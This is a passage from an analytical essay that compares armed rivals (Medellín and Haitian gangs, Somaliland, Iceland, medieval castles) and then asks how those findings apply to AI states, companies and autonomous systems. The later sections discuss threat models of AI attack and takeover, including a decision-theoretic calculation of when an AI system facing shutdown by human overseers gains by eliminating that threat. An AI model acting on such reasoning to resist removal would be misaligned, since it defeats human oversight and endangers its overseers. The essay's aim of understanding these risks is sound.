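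Petro's successor, Abelardo de la Espriella, took office on 7 August 2026. That day, *Atención* (Yepes Vidal, 2026) reported that guards seemed to be moving gang leaders out of the Itagüí prison, though officials had not confirmed it. De la Espriella ended the talks on 4 September, as *Gobierno terminó mesas de diálogo con Comuneros del Sur y bandas* (Ortega, 2026) reported. He also ordered extraditions, according to *¡Les 'pateó el tablero'! De La Espriella acabó los diálogos* (Noreña, 2026).

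The pact may survive the end of the talks, because the razones made it without them. Separating and extraditing the leaders is more dangerous, because Don Berna's extradition set off the war of 2008. The gangs may cope better this time, since they now depend on boards with many members instead of one man.

### From two federations to Viv Ansanm

For most of the years after 2000, many small gangs fought each other in Haiti. In 2020 a former police officer, Jimmy Chérizier, united nine Port-au-Prince gangs in a federation called G9, and its enemies formed another, G-Pèp. The two fought over whole districts. In July 2022, ten days of fighting in Cité Soleil, a poor coastal district, left more than 470 people dead, injured or missing, according to the United Nations.

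In September 2023 the federations announced an alliance, Viv Ansanm, which means "living together" in Haitian Creole. They soon resumed fighting each other, but joined forces at the end of February 2024, while the prime minister, Ariel Henry, was in Kenya arranging for a foreign police force to fight them. The gangs attacked police stations, the airport and the port, and freed more than 4,000 inmates from the two main prisons. Henry could not fly home, and on 11 March he announced that he would resign.

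The UN counted about 5,600 people killed in Haiti in 2024, over 1,000 more than in 2023. The number of people who had fled their homes roughly tripled that year, to about a million. Euronews' *UN chief in Haiti as gang violence soars, displaced people hit 1.5m* (2026) puts the number at 1.5 million by June 2026, which is more than one Haitian in ten. The Rio Times' *UN Counts 4,595 Killed in Haiti This Year* (2026) gives UN figures of 4,595 people killed and 2,050 injured by armed violence from January to October 2026. At that pace, about 5,500 people would be killed over the full year, close to the 2024 level.

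These totals overstate how many civilians the gangs kill, because they cover all armed violence in the country. In the UN's quarterly reports for 2025, police operations accounted for more than half of the deaths, and many of the dead were gang members. *Haiti Gang Violence Killed 613 Around the Capital in Five Months* (Rojas, 2026) reports a narrower UN figure of at least 613 people killed in gang violence around the capital from March to July 2026. The displacement figures are less ambiguous, since hundreds of thousands of people left after the gangs joined forces.

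There is less evidence about how completely the gangs stopped fighting each other. The large battles between the two federations ended, but Blattman still counts Haiti after 2023 among places with competing confederations, along with Medellín during its war. The peace has also begun to fail. *Report offers new insight into Haitian gangs as general election looms* (Coto, 2026) describes a UN expert report that found "violent fractures" in Viv Ansanm.

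### Why the results differed

A truce frees fighters, and the gangs in Medellín and Port-au-Prince used them differently. Suppose two gang federations have 1,000 fighters each, and each needs 700 to guard their shared border. If peace lets each cut its guard to 100, together they can send 1,800 fighters against the police, where before either could send only 300. The risk to civilians then depends on what the gangs want those fighters to do.

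In Medellín, the gangs mostly wanted the state to leave them alone. An attack on the police would have brought specialised units into their neighbourhoods and driven away customers. Haiti's gangs wanted to keep a foreign force out and bring down the prime minister, and the police were too weak to stop them. The Haitian gangs also have political and business patrons, and a gang that is paid to frighten a politician's opponents has no reason to hide its violence. The UN experts accused a former legislator of sponsoring a 2025 attack on Kenscoff, a farming area near the capital, that killed more than 100 people. He denies the accusation.

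Medellín's gangs also depend more than Port-au-Prince's on the people who live in or visit their neighbourhoods. The city is fairly rich, and drug buyers stay away when gangs fight. Gangs in Port-au-Prince rely more on kidnapping, tolls on main roads and their patrons. A gang that controls a highway can tax the trucks even if everyone living beside it has fled, much as militias in eastern Congo could tax coltan on the path from a mine while neglecting the villages. Port-au-Prince's gangs can also replace lost members cheaply. According to the UN experts, children get about $1,000 and a motorcycle for joining, then $114 to $190 every two weeks.

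Who can punish a killing also matters. In Medellín, the razones can use the prisons to punish killers, but the gangs of Port-au-Prince emptied the prisons in their city. In December 2024 a gang leader in the Wharf Jérémie district had more than 200 people killed, most of them elderly, because he blamed witchcraft for his son's illness. He belonged to Viv Ansanm, but there is no public sign that his allies punished him. Even in Medellín, the rules mostly protect police officers and other criminals. Residents are safer mainly because fewer gunmen are fighting in their streets and because any murder attracts the police.

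### Explanations that two cities cannot separate

All three differences could stem from the strength of the state. Medellín has a well-funded city government and an effective police force, which make it dangerous to attack the state, allow a rich drug market to develop and keep the prisons working. On this view, the gangs' pact matters less than the police who help sustain it. Blattman and colleagues suggest that gangs govern most in "semi-strong" states, which can threaten gangs but not eliminate them.

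El Salvador offers a partial test of how much gangs' source of income matters. Its gangs lived mainly by extortion, had almost no drug market to protect and provided residents with little order. Yet homicides halved when the government helped the main gangs agree on a truce in about 2012. Gangs that rely on extortion therefore don't always turn on civilians after making a pact. The truce collapsed, and by 2015 the homicide rate was above 100 per 100,000. Some scholars think the truce had strengthened the leaders' control over their gangs.

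Some of the deaths after the Viv Ansanm merger may reflect an earlier trend, since killings in Haiti had already doubled between 2022 and 2023, while the federations were still at war. Vigilante groups, which spread across the country in 2023, and tougher police operations also added to the death toll. Medellín's gangs had spent more than a decade building rules and learning from a disastrous war before their pact held, whereas Viv Ansanm went on the offensive within months.

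The fractures in Viv Ansanm may show how much the alliance itself contributed to the harm to civilians. If it harmed them mainly by freeing fighters from guarding against rival gangs, civilians should be somewhat safer once the gangs have to guard against each other again. Romain Le Cour of the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research network, expects the opposite. He told Coto that the break-up exposes people to new violence in areas that had become calmer, and that each leader will now make his own deals with politicians before the elections. It will be hard to tell which prediction is right, because a UN-backed Gang Suppression Force is deploying at the same time. *Haiti Security and Crime Explained 2026* (Mendoza, 2026) reported that gangs still held large parts of the capital as of November 2026.

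## What the cases share and where they differ

Haiti's Viv Ansanm began to split within three years, while Iceland's chieftains went more than two and a half centuries without a large war. The table lists them with the other cases. The decisiveness column is a judgement based on how the fighting went, because nobody measured decisiveness directly.

| Case | Armed actors | Decisiveness | Security of tenure | Income | Outside powers | How long order lasted | How it ended | What civilians got |
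|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Congo (Basile) | One militia, later a stronger army | Low: losers hid in the forest | High until 2009, then very low | Poll tax, tolls | Rwanda, UN | About 4 years | Army offensive | Taxes and some protection, then raids |
| Southern Somalia, 1995–2006 | Many clan militias, none dominant | Low | Moderate | Trade, local taxes, aid | Ethiopia, US, donors | 11 years of uneasy peace | Islamic courts' victory, then invasion | Low taxes, little safety for weak clans |
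| Somaliland | Several clan militias, then one government | Low: wars ended in talks | High after 1997 | Port, livestock | Few until recently | Since 1997 in the centre | Broke down only in the east | Elections, but Las Anod shelled |
| Iceland | 36–39 chieftaincies, later six families | Probably low | High | Farms, followers, tithe | Norway from about 1220 | Over 250 years | Civil war, then Norwegian rule | Courts, for those with strong backers |
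| Nuer | Many kin groups of similar size | Low among Nuer | High | Cattle, raids | Few before British conquest | Unknown | British conquest | Compensation for Nuer, none for Dinka |
| Afghanistan | Four large factions | Low until the Taliban | Low | Foreign money and arms | Pakistan, Iran, Uzbekistan | Alliances changed yearly | Taliban conquest | About 25,000 dead in Kabul in 1994 |
| Tajikistan | Dozens of small militias | High for a large coalition | Low for most commanders | State posts, bribes | Russia, Uzbekistan | Coalition shrank over 14 years | One president | Mass flight, then extortion until 1994 |
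| Georgia | Two main warlords | High in the capital | Low | State posts, bribes | Russia, Western donors | About 3 years | One president | Extortion until 1995 |
| Medellín | 17–19 razones, none dominant | Unclear | High for most gangs | Drugs, fees, loans | US, through extradition | Over 10 years | No known end | Few murders, regular extortion |
| Port-au-Prince | Two federations, then one alliance | High against police | Uncertain | Kidnapping, tolls, patrons | Foreign police forces | Under 3 years | Splitting by 2026 | Mass killing and flight |

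### Equality seldom lasted

Rough equality of power lasted longer than a generation only in Iceland and among the Nuer. Medellín's razones have kept it for more than ten years, but they operate in a state with police and prisons. Southern Somalia's militias kept a poor sort of peace for eleven years. In Iceland, Afghanistan, Tajikistan and Georgia, most of the contested territory ended up under one ruler. Somaliland's clans built a common government within six years after the dictator fell.

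Stable order and predation coexisted in these cases, so asking which of the two armed equals settle into presents a false choice. The FDLR both taxed and looted, the Nuer compensated each other and raided the Dinka, and Somaliland's army shelled Las Anod the year before its president accepted defeat in an election. These groups treated people differently depending on whether they expected to need them again and whether those people could retaliate.

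"Cycle" is also a poor word for most of what happened. Predation usually began after a change, such as a shift in a mineral price or the start of an offensive, and eased once the armed groups understood their new situation. Kabul, where factions kept making and breaking alliances, comes closest to a real cycle.

Medellín and central Somaliland had both order among armed groups and protection for civilians, while Kabul had neither. In Port-au-Prince the gangs mostly stopped fighting each other, but civilians fared no better. Civilians almost never lived safely while armed groups fought around them. The nearest example is the Congolese villages that did better under a militia during the war because it kept other gunmen out. Peace among armed groups therefore looks close to necessary for civilians' safety, but it is clearly not enough.

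### How the ten conditions held up

Because the cases differ in many ways at once, the number that fit a condition matters less than how researchers established the fit.

The armed actors' source of income is the best-supported explanation for how the cases differ. It fits eastern Congo, Somaliland, Afghanistan, Medellín and Port-au-Prince. The evidence in Congo comes from price shocks, and in Medellín from comparing blocks on either side of a redrawn district border. M23 is an exception because it holds a rich coltan mine but still sets up offices in the cities. El Salvador's gangs were another, since they lived by extortion but halved the number of killings under a truce. A group's source of income seems to determine how much it gains by sparing people, but other aims can outweigh that gain.

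Strong evidence supports security of tenure as an explanation of how groups treat civilians, although the one good test covers only 18 villages and a single militia. Henn and colleagues also looked outside Congo, and a version of their paper, *Monopoly of Taxation* (2024), reports unusually high rebel violence against civilians in sub-Saharan Africa after armies tried to retake territory. They call this evidence suggestive. Tajikistan and Georgia fit the explanation too, because militias there left the streets once commanders knew which of them would keep their posts. *Local Orders in an Age of International Disorder* concludes similarly, from Afghanistan, Colombia and elsewhere, that armed groups invest in governing when both they and the population expect the groups' control to last.

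The models also predicted that a long future could make destroying a rival worthwhile. No case clearly supports this, and two count against it. Medellín's bosses and Somaliland's clan leaders expected to be around for a long time, yet they chose to settle with their rivals.

Four cases fit the prediction about sudden shifts in strength: Kabul's broken alliances, the Issa Musa's refusal to disarm first, the FDLR's looting, and the adjustments that Medellín's boards make. Most of this evidence is narrative. Tajikistan's commanders are a partial exception because they joined a president who later had the strength to remove them. Many of them, however, had no better option.

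Only narrative accounts from Afghanistan and Somaliland support the idea that it matters whether a winner can eliminate its rivals for good. In Afghanistan, weak factions feared that a victorious ally would eliminate them. In Somaliland, clans compromised after learning that none could eliminate the others.

Newcomers made things worse in Congo, Tajikistan, Georgia and Medellín. But in Iceland, the fixed number of chieftaincies helped a few families take over. Keeping newcomers out may therefore protect a peace for years while slowly destroying the equality it depends on. All of this evidence comes from historical narratives or from trends without a comparison group.

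The freedom to leave helped Somali herders, and it helped Icelandic farmers as long as they had another chieftain nearby. It did not restrain Haiti's gangs, which could live off highway tolls. People's freedom to leave can restrain an armed actor only if that actor lives off them.

The cases give little support to the idea that undisciplined members slow an arms race. In Medellín, Iceland and Somalia, bosses or relatives who could punish a violent member kept quarrels from spreading. Weak discipline did shorten the Georgian warlords' careers, but this led to rule by one president rather than a balance of power among the warlords.

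The cases leave three conditions largely untested. The FDLR lost its income and its security together, so we can't tell from its looting what poverty alone does. The idea that mixed followers encourage power sharing fits Iceland, where neighbours followed different chieftains, but not Kabul, a mixed city that the factions wrecked. The stalemates in Kabul and Somaliland seem to fit the idea that low decisiveness lets rivals coexist, but they can't test it, because they are also the only evidence that decisiveness was low.

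### Fighting over networks instead of land

The models mostly assume that armed actors want territory. In *Fictional States & Atomized Public Spheres*, Reno (2017) argues that armed groups in collapsed states such as Liberia, Somalia, Congo and Libya care less about territory than about controlling social and commercial networks, including smuggling routes and the connections that used to run through the president's office.

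Reno traces this to how the last ruler governed. By 2001, coups had succeeded in 30 of sub-Saharan Africa's 48 countries, so presidents had good reason to fear their own armies. Some presidents weakened their armies and ministries, let politicians run private gangs, and stirred up local disputes so that nobody could unite against them. In Sierra Leone in the early 1980s, members of politicians' paramilitaries outnumbered the national army four to one. The gangs were already in place when such a ruler fell, and many militia leaders in Somalia, Congo and Liberia in the 1990s had been ministers or business partners of the old president.

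These militias switch sides against any group that comes close to dominating the rest, and Christia found much the same in Kabul. Switching sides preserves multiple armed actors, but it does so by prolonging the war, so a balance of power can last for decades without being peaceful. Reno thinks it also defeats both foreign peacekeepers and would-be state-builders.

Families hedge in a similar way, by placing relatives in several armed groups and trading information with all of them. Gluckman expected divided loyalties like these to create pressure for a settlement. In Reno's account, they help a family survive a war it can't stop. The difference may be that a Nuer man could press his own cousins to accept cattle, while a Somali family with one son in each militia has little influence over any of the militias.

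Reno's best comparison covers only three countries. Gaddafi ruled Libya by manipulating kinship networks, and many militias appeared when he lost control, whereas the rulers of Tunisia and Egypt relied on regular security forces. Reno's account fits Somali politicians and the patrons of Haitian gangs better than it fits the NDC-R, with its census and tax receipts, or the many groups that the ICRC finds have held the same ground for years. But if he is even partly right, some of the differences in the table come from what the previous government did to its own society, which none of the ten conditions covers.

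### Whether more parties mean longer wars

Cross-national studies can use far more wars than the cases here to test whether the number of rivals matters. Cunningham, in *Barriers to Peace in Civil Wars*, examined more than 200 civil wars since the Second World War and counted their "veto players", actors able to block a settlement and carry on the war alone. Wars with more veto players lasted longer, killed more people, were more likely to involve genocide and were followed by shorter periods of peace.

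The effect on duration is large. According to a post on the University of Oxford's politics blog that cites this research, one more veto player can cut a war's chance of ending at any given time by two-thirds. *The effects of veto players on conflict severity, genocide, and the duration of peace* (2012), a chapter of Cunningham's book, reports that a war with four veto players is nearly four times as likely to last thirteen years as a war with two. These figures are consistent. If a war between two veto players has an 11% chance of ending each year, it has a 22% chance of lasting thirteen years. Adding two veto players, each of whom cuts the yearly chance by two-thirds, would lower it to about 1.2% and raise the chance of the war lasting thirteen years to 85%.

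A settlement is harder to reach with more parties because fewer deals exist that everyone prefers to fighting, it is harder to tell who is winning, and each group gains by holding out to be the last to sign. *Strategic rebels* adds that a group that demobilises early loses its power to bargain, to spoil or enforce a deal, and to protect its own people. Each group therefore has a reason to keep its fighters for as long as the others do.

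Tajikistan's dozens of militias were easier to bring under one government than Kabul's four large factions, partly because few of the militias were veto players, while all four factions were. The number of groups that can each wreck a settlement alone seems to matter more than the total number of groups.

The statistics may overstate the effect, because a war that is hard to end for other reasons has more time to attract new groups and foreign sponsors. The peacebuilding record is even weaker evidence because it covers so few missions. According to the Oxford post, United Nations efforts succeeded in 10 of 16 two-party wars and 3 of 11 wars with more parties. A gap at least that large would occur by chance about 12% of the time even if the number of parties made no difference. Findley and Rudloff (2012), in *Combatant Fragmentation and the Dynamics of Civil Wars*, simulated wars in which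 groups split. They found that splitting did not always prolong the war and that these wars often ended in agreements, but a simulation can't establish how often this happens in real wars.

Civilians also tend to be in more danger when there are more rival groups, though the evidence is mixed. *Competing for the Crown*, which used monthly data on African conflicts from 1989 to 2010, found that existing rebel groups attack civilians more when a new faction enters the war. *Your space or mine?* found that militants in sub-Saharan Africa were most likely to target civilians where they held territory and also faced competitors. This fits the Congolese evidence, because a group in that position can reach civilians but has good reason to doubt that it will keep control of them.

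By contrast, *Violent Competition and Terrorist Restraint* studied 290 organisations in civil wars between 1970 and 2018. As fighting between militant groups became extreme, high-profile attacks on civilians made up a smaller share of their violence, probably because the groups were short of resources and needed local support. A smaller share does not necessarily mean fewer civilian deaths, and the finding does not cover less visible harm such as robbery and forced labour.

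### Castles and cannon

Medieval Europe offers a much longer test. *The State and the Monopolization of Violence* (2026), by Christoffer Cappelen and Jacob Gerner Hariri, covers the years 1000 to 1700 and presents the first empirical measure of how far a ruler monopolised force, based on the share of castles the crown controlled. *Tracing the Origins of the Early Modern State* (2022), also by Cappelen and Hariri, introduced the data and showed that the measure agrees well with historians' accounts of Denmark, Sweden and England.

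*Castles* (Desierto and Koyama, 2026) used the same data for 1088 to 1500 and found no trend towards a royal monopoly. The crown held about 24% of castles in England, 8% in France and at most 39% in Castile. Most castles belonged to barons and other lords throughout those four centuries. This is compatible with an eventual royal monopoly if most of the change came after 1500.

Desierto and Koyama argue that private castles, which many scholars have read as a sign of disorder, held kingdoms together by solving a commitment problem. Suppose a realm has resources worth 100, of which the king keeps half and a baron is promised a tenth. If the king breaks his promise and takes the baron's tenth, he will have 60% of whatever remains. A baron whose castle protects resources worth 20 can withdraw them, which leaves the king with 60% of 80, or 48. That is less than the 50 he already had, so he keeps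 his word. If the castle protects only 5, cheating brings him 57. Barons who know this are more willing to join a king when they have strong castles.

Cannon then made fighting more decisive. A weaker side had been able to survive in a castle that could hold out for months, but artillery could now take one in a day. Desierto and Koyama count 3 pitched battles among 60 engagements in the English barons' war of 1215–17, and 20 among 54 in the Wars of the Roses, after cannon had spread. In late fifteenth-century England, where nobles as well as kings had guns, rebellions came one after another, and even crushing victories brought no lasting peace. The French crown concentrated artillery in its own hands, survived two large revolts and built a centralised state sooner than England did.

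This is better evidence about decisiveness than any of the ten cases, because the weapon changed while much of the political system stayed the same. It supports the prediction that a balance among armed rivals breaks down when attack becomes easier, and suggests that what follows depends on who gets the new weapon. But it covers only two countries, and Desierto and Koyama acknowledge that England's civil wars had many causes.

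Feudal kings also ranked above their barons and could demand the use of the barons' castles in wartime. The model leaves out peasants, so it explains why a king and his barons might keep their bargains but not how either treated the people who worked their land.

### What the surviving record leaves out

All of this evidence over-represents orders that lasted. Iceland's chieftains kept the peace long enough for Icelanders to write down their laws and quarrels. Evans-Pritchard wrote his book about the Nuer, who had quadrupled their territory, and not about the communities they drove out. Researchers may never hear of a gang truce that fails in a month. The University of Copenhagen's *Castles* project drew its sample from national registries, which probably miss many small forts that left no ruins. The true record of armed equals is therefore probably worse than the table shows.

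The sources can also be biased in the other direction. Desierto and Koyama point out that much of the evidence against private castles comes from churchmen who favoured kings and from lawyers who worked for them. Writers employed by a central ruler had good reason to describe life without one as chaos.

Outside powers were involved in most of these places. Only Iceland before about 1220 and the Nuer before the British conquest were largely free of them, though Somaliland came fairly close in the 1990s. *The Dynamics of Competitive Intervention* (Han and Keskin, 2025) notes that civil wars tend to last longer when foreign states support both the government and the rebels. Kabul's factions might have made peace, or one might have won, if Pakistan, Iran and Uzbekistan had stopped funding them. Foreign money may explain much of why the wars that look most like a natural result of equal strength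 lasted so long.

Scholars also mean different things by stability. *Local Orders in an Age of International Disorder* defines it as control that people expect to last, and notes that they may prefer brutal but predictable rule to a corrupt and chaotic state. Desierto and Koyama judge stability by how few rebellions there are, while Cappelen and Hariri measure progress towards a single holder of force. In 1154 England had 225 baronial castles and 49 royal ones. That makes it a state in its infancy on Cappelen and Hariri's measure, but on Desierto and Koyama's reading, the barons' castles helped keep the kingdom stable.

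## Which findings about rivalry carry over to AI actors

The armed rivals in the human cases aged, could not copy themselves and usually needed years to build up their forces. AI actors may differ in all these respects, and they differ from one another. A company that builds AI can sue its rivals, and prosecutors can charge its managers. A state whose power rests on AI has courts and signs treaties, but nobody can reliably force a strong state to keep its treaties. An AI system pursuing its own goals outside human control would answer to no court. The table gives a judgment of how well each finding fits these three kinds of actor.

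| Finding | State relying on AI | AI company under law | Autonomous AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rough equality can last for years | In part | In part | Doubtful |
| A balance breaks when attack gets easier | Carries over | In part: courts can undo a conquest | Carries over |
| A long future can make it worth eliminating a rival | In part: leaders age and lose office | Mostly fails: the law punishes it | Carries over |
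| Secure rulers tax instead of looting | While it needs taxpayers | While it needs customers | Only if it needs people |
| Sudden shifts in strength break deals | Carries over | In part: courts enforce contracts | Carries over, unless it can prove its intentions |
| War pays less when the loser can return | Carries over | In part | Carries over, more strongly if it can copy itself |
| Undisciplined members slow an arms race | In part | In part | Fails if its members are copies with the same goals |
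| Outside powers can prolong or end a rivalry | In part, through chip supply | Carries over | Fails if it makes its own chips and power |

### How much a few months' lead is worth

Iceland's leading families took about a century to collect the chieftaincies, but AI systems improve much faster. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' AI research abilities are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. If the longest task a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need for it, doubled every three and a half months, a developer seven months ahead would have models that handle tasks four times as long as its rival's. An opinion article, African Futures and Innovation's *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, puts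 the gap between the United States and China at seven months and calls it essentially parity.

Whether seven months counts as parity depends on what the leader could do in that time. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein built a simple model of this for autonomous systems, which they call the Lag-Attack-Defense model. Two AI systems go through the same development, one later than the other. The first then needs some time to plan and carry out an attack that would permanently disable an undefended rival. The second needs some time to prepare a defence. The first prevails if

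attack time < lag + defence time.

The time each system takes to develop doesn't matter, because it is the same for both and cancels out.

In the first example, the follower lags the leader by 60 on average, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3. If these are days, the leader strikes on day 6 and the follower's defence would not be ready until day 63. Each of the three times is uncertain by a few days, but with an average margin of 57 days, the leader almost certainly prevails. In the second example, the lag is 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence still takes 3, so the defence is ready on day 18, twelve days before the attack. The combined uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 4.4 days, which gives the leader only a 0.3% chance of striking before the defence is ready.

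The follower can survive a lag no longer than the attack time minus the defence time. That limit is 3 days in the first example and 27 days in the second, so a seven-month lag would be fatal in both.

For states and companies, the model probably overstates the danger. In the model, the follower has no defence until its own AI system is ready, whereas a real state already has an army, backup copies of its data and perhaps nuclear weapons. An attack in the model also either achieves nothing or settles the conflict, while most attacks in the human cases fell somewhere in between.

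Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let the leader choose whether to attack. Suppose it values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60 and a failed attack at 20. It gains by attacking if its chance of success is above 50%. If failure would do it less harm, so that it values a failed attack at 55, it gains by attacking if its chance is above about 11%. They conclude that the leader will nearly always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. The law would penalize a company for a failed attack, and a court could also take away what it won in a successful one. An autonomous system would face a penalty only if its rivals could retaliate.

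More rivals make an attack less attractive, because the leader has to beat all of them. If it has an 80% chance of beating each one, it has a 41% chance of beating four and a 13% chance of beating nine. This assumes the rivals fail independently, which would be wrong if they all ran on the same software and shared its flaws. An AI system that doesn't know whether it is ahead also has more reason to defend itself, since an unseen rival may be about to strike.

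### Whether a lead would grow

Millidge gives several reasons to think that a lead of a few months would not turn into dominance. Training a successor takes three to six months, so a developer three months ahead completes at most one extra round of improvement. Returns also seem to diminish, since each equal gain in a model's accuracy has required doubling the training resources. Chips and power stations take months or years to build, no matter how capable the AI ordering them is. Rivals can also combine against the leader, as they did in Kabul.

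On the other hand, he argues that human empires and companies stop growing partly because their members pursue their own interests and communicate slowly. AI systems might have much less trouble with both, and so might keep gaining from size for longer.

The newest evidence somewhat weakens the case for slow improvement. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR estimates the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

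Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that such forecasts rest on benchmarks, while real work is much messier. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths projected from benchmarks were 33 times those OpenAI had measured internally and 41 times those Google had measured internally. This is a strong objection to extrapolating from benchmarks, but a weaker one to METR's estimate of how fast one company is actually progressing.

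A balance of power depends less on how much AI speeds up research than on whether it does so for everyone. Suppose one developer is seven months ahead and both start to work twice as fast. The follower reaches the leader's present level in three and a half months, and the gap in capability stays the same. If only the leader speeds up, after a year it is nineteen months ahead at the follower's pace. A company that sells its best model speeds up its rivals too, unlike one that keeps the model to itself. METR studied a single company, so its estimate can't show whether any developer is widening its lead.

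Rough equality among states and companies could therefore last a while, though it is less secure than equality among militias that recruit one village at a time. Among autonomous systems that improve themselves, there is little reason to expect equality to last unless attacks are slow or the other systems join forces against one that pulls ahead.

### Whether AI makes attack or defence easier

The contest models predict that rivals can coexist when decisiveness is low, but a new weapon can raise decisiveness, as medieval cannon did. This mechanism doesn't depend on the rivals being human. However, nobody knows how decisive a conflict between AI actors would be, and the best available evidence comes from computer security.

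Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that attackers have the advantage when both sides invest little. Suppose a program has 20 serious flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The chance that the defender has fixed the flaw the attacker found is only 1 in 20. If both find all 20 and the defender fixes them in time, the attacker has none left to use. AI makes flaws easier for both sides to find, so it could eventually favour defence, provided that repairs keep up with discoveries.

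Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit software flaws. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by an investment firm, describes one attack in detail. On 31 August, one person directed a few hundred AI agents at a print-management program with two flaws that had been public for four days. The agents broke into their first victim within four hours. The security company GreyNoise counted 395 compromised organisations, half of them schools, in 48 countries. The attacker used a cheap model that anyone can download.

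In the other case, two flaws in PHP, the language most websites run on, leaked before a fix was available. Amazon's decoy servers recorded attempts to exploit them 12 hours before the fix came out, and working attacks followed within three days.

In both cases, attackers exploited the days before people installed a patch. The cases are much weaker evidence about two powerful AI actors, since each would constantly search its own code for flaws and could patch them within minutes. A break-in also falls far short of permanently disabling a rival. Millidge thinks the balance in computer security generally favours defence, though he suspects that a superintelligent attacker would be very strong. The cases do suggest that cheap AI makes it easier to prey on targets with weak defences, such as schools, whatever its effect on the balance among powerful actors.

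Physical defences are harder to update than software. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine, which shipbuilders began in 2020 and expect to finish in 2031. The navy plans to use these submarines until late in the century. If AI helped a rival learn to track them before then, the United States might be unable to quickly restore its deterrent. States are more exposed to this risk than companies because their security depends on equipment that takes a decade to replace.

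Decisiveness could therefore stay low for years and then rise suddenly. Militias seldom faced such a sudden rise, because most fought with the same rifles throughout.

### What a long future does to actors that do not age

Olson's bandit treats villagers better when he expects to stay, while Skaperdas's warlord may attack a rival because he expects a long future. An AI system that does not age is not necessarily an extreme case of either, because its owner could shut it down or a rival could destroy it tomorrow.

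Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, works out how the two interact for an AI system that humans might shut down. It earns 1 unit in each period and faces a chance q of removal. With a discount factor δ, accepting that risk is worth

1 / (1 − δ(1 − q)).

This is Olson's formula for the value of taxing, with 1 − q as security of tenure. If δ is 0.99 and q is 1%, that value is about 50 units. If the AI removes the threat for good, it gives up its income in the first period and then receives income worth δ/(1 − δ), or 99 units. It therefore gains by attacking unless it loses more than about 49 units in the fight.

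Saklakov assumes the attack always works. Suppose instead that a failed attack ends the AI system, and the system loses nothing else by fighting. The table shows how likely success must be before the system gains by attacking.

| Discount factor | 0.1% risk of removal per period | 1% risk | 10% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 92% | 51% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 50% | 9% | 1% |

As Skaperdas predicts, a more patient system will attack at worse odds. Greater security raises the odds a system needs before it will attack. Patience alone therefore makes an actor dangerous to whoever threatens it, and the danger falls only if the actor also becomes more secure. Saklakov writes about human overseers, but the same calculation applies when the threat is another AI system.

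Additional rivals change the result, as they did in Skaperdas's example. If defeating one rival only halves the risk of removal, from 1% to 0.5%, a system with a discount factor of 0.99 needs a 76% chance of success instead of 51%.

The settlements in Medellín and Somaliland are weak evidence about an actor that might plan for centuries, because a human leader of fifty has good reason to prefer twenty years of peace, and an actor with a longer future may not. It is also unclear whether AI systems would be patient, since their training would determine how much they valued the future. Companies also replace their models often. A system that expected to be replaced next year by a successor with other goals would be less secure in its position than a Congolese militia, and might act like a roving bandit, taking what it could before it was replaced.

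States and companies plan mostly around the futures of the people who run them. Presidents face elections and managers answer to shareholders, so AI changes what these leaders can do more than it changes how far ahead they plan.

### Whether AI actors could prove their intentions

Rivals can fail to agree even when a deal would leave both better off. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the standard bargaining model of war to AI. Suppose war would destroy a fifth of what two equal rivals are fighting over. Each expects to get 40% from war, so both would prefer any split that gives each of them more than 40%. But if each believes it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56%, and no split can give both that much.

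Goldstein thinks such disagreement is especially likely with AI. A score on a multiple-choice test doesn't translate into a chance of victory, AI systems have fought no past wars to judge by, and even their developers can't fully explain what they do. He also expects sudden jumps in capability, which would make compensation difficult, as in the example of the militia whose new weapons arrive next year.

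Goldstein is writing about war between AI systems and humanity, so only some of his argument applies to rivalry among AI actors. Human enemies have often limited their wars by sparing each other's cities or stopping at a river. He worries that AI systems would have no cities or civilians of their own and so no reason to respect such limits. Two AI systems would at least have the same kinds of things to lose, such as data centres, and might agree to spare those, but it is not obvious that they would also spare people's homes.

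*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. Spending money now to show good faith doesn't work, because an aggressive government would spend the same amount to avoid being attacked before it was ready. A public promise puts the country's reputation at stake, but a state that dominated the world might no longer care about its reputation. Even a sincere government could lose an election, and its successor might not keep the promise.

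Patell and Guest consider deposits more promising. The leading state would hand over assets that it would lose if it broke its word. The deposit would have to be worth more than everything the state could gain by cheating, but a sum that looks enormous today could look trivial after years of AI-driven growth. They also think restraint is more feasible when rivals are unsure how large the lead will be or how long it will last, because a rival then needs only enough reassurance to make war look worse than waiting.

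The alternative is to make cheating impossible. A state could build AI systems that lack dangerous abilities or refuse to use them, but its rivals would need to know that the systems they had inspected stayed that way and that the state had no others. Anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply train it to stop refusing. A harmless system might also help design a dangerous successor.

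Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose verifying compliance with a tamper-resistant processor attached to each AI chip. The processor would report what the chip had computed, or block computations that broke agreed rules. Two blocs that distrusted each other could each supply one of these processors, and the chip would lock if the processors' outputs differed. The blocs could change the rules only if all or most of them signed the change, so no state could suddenly leave the agreement.

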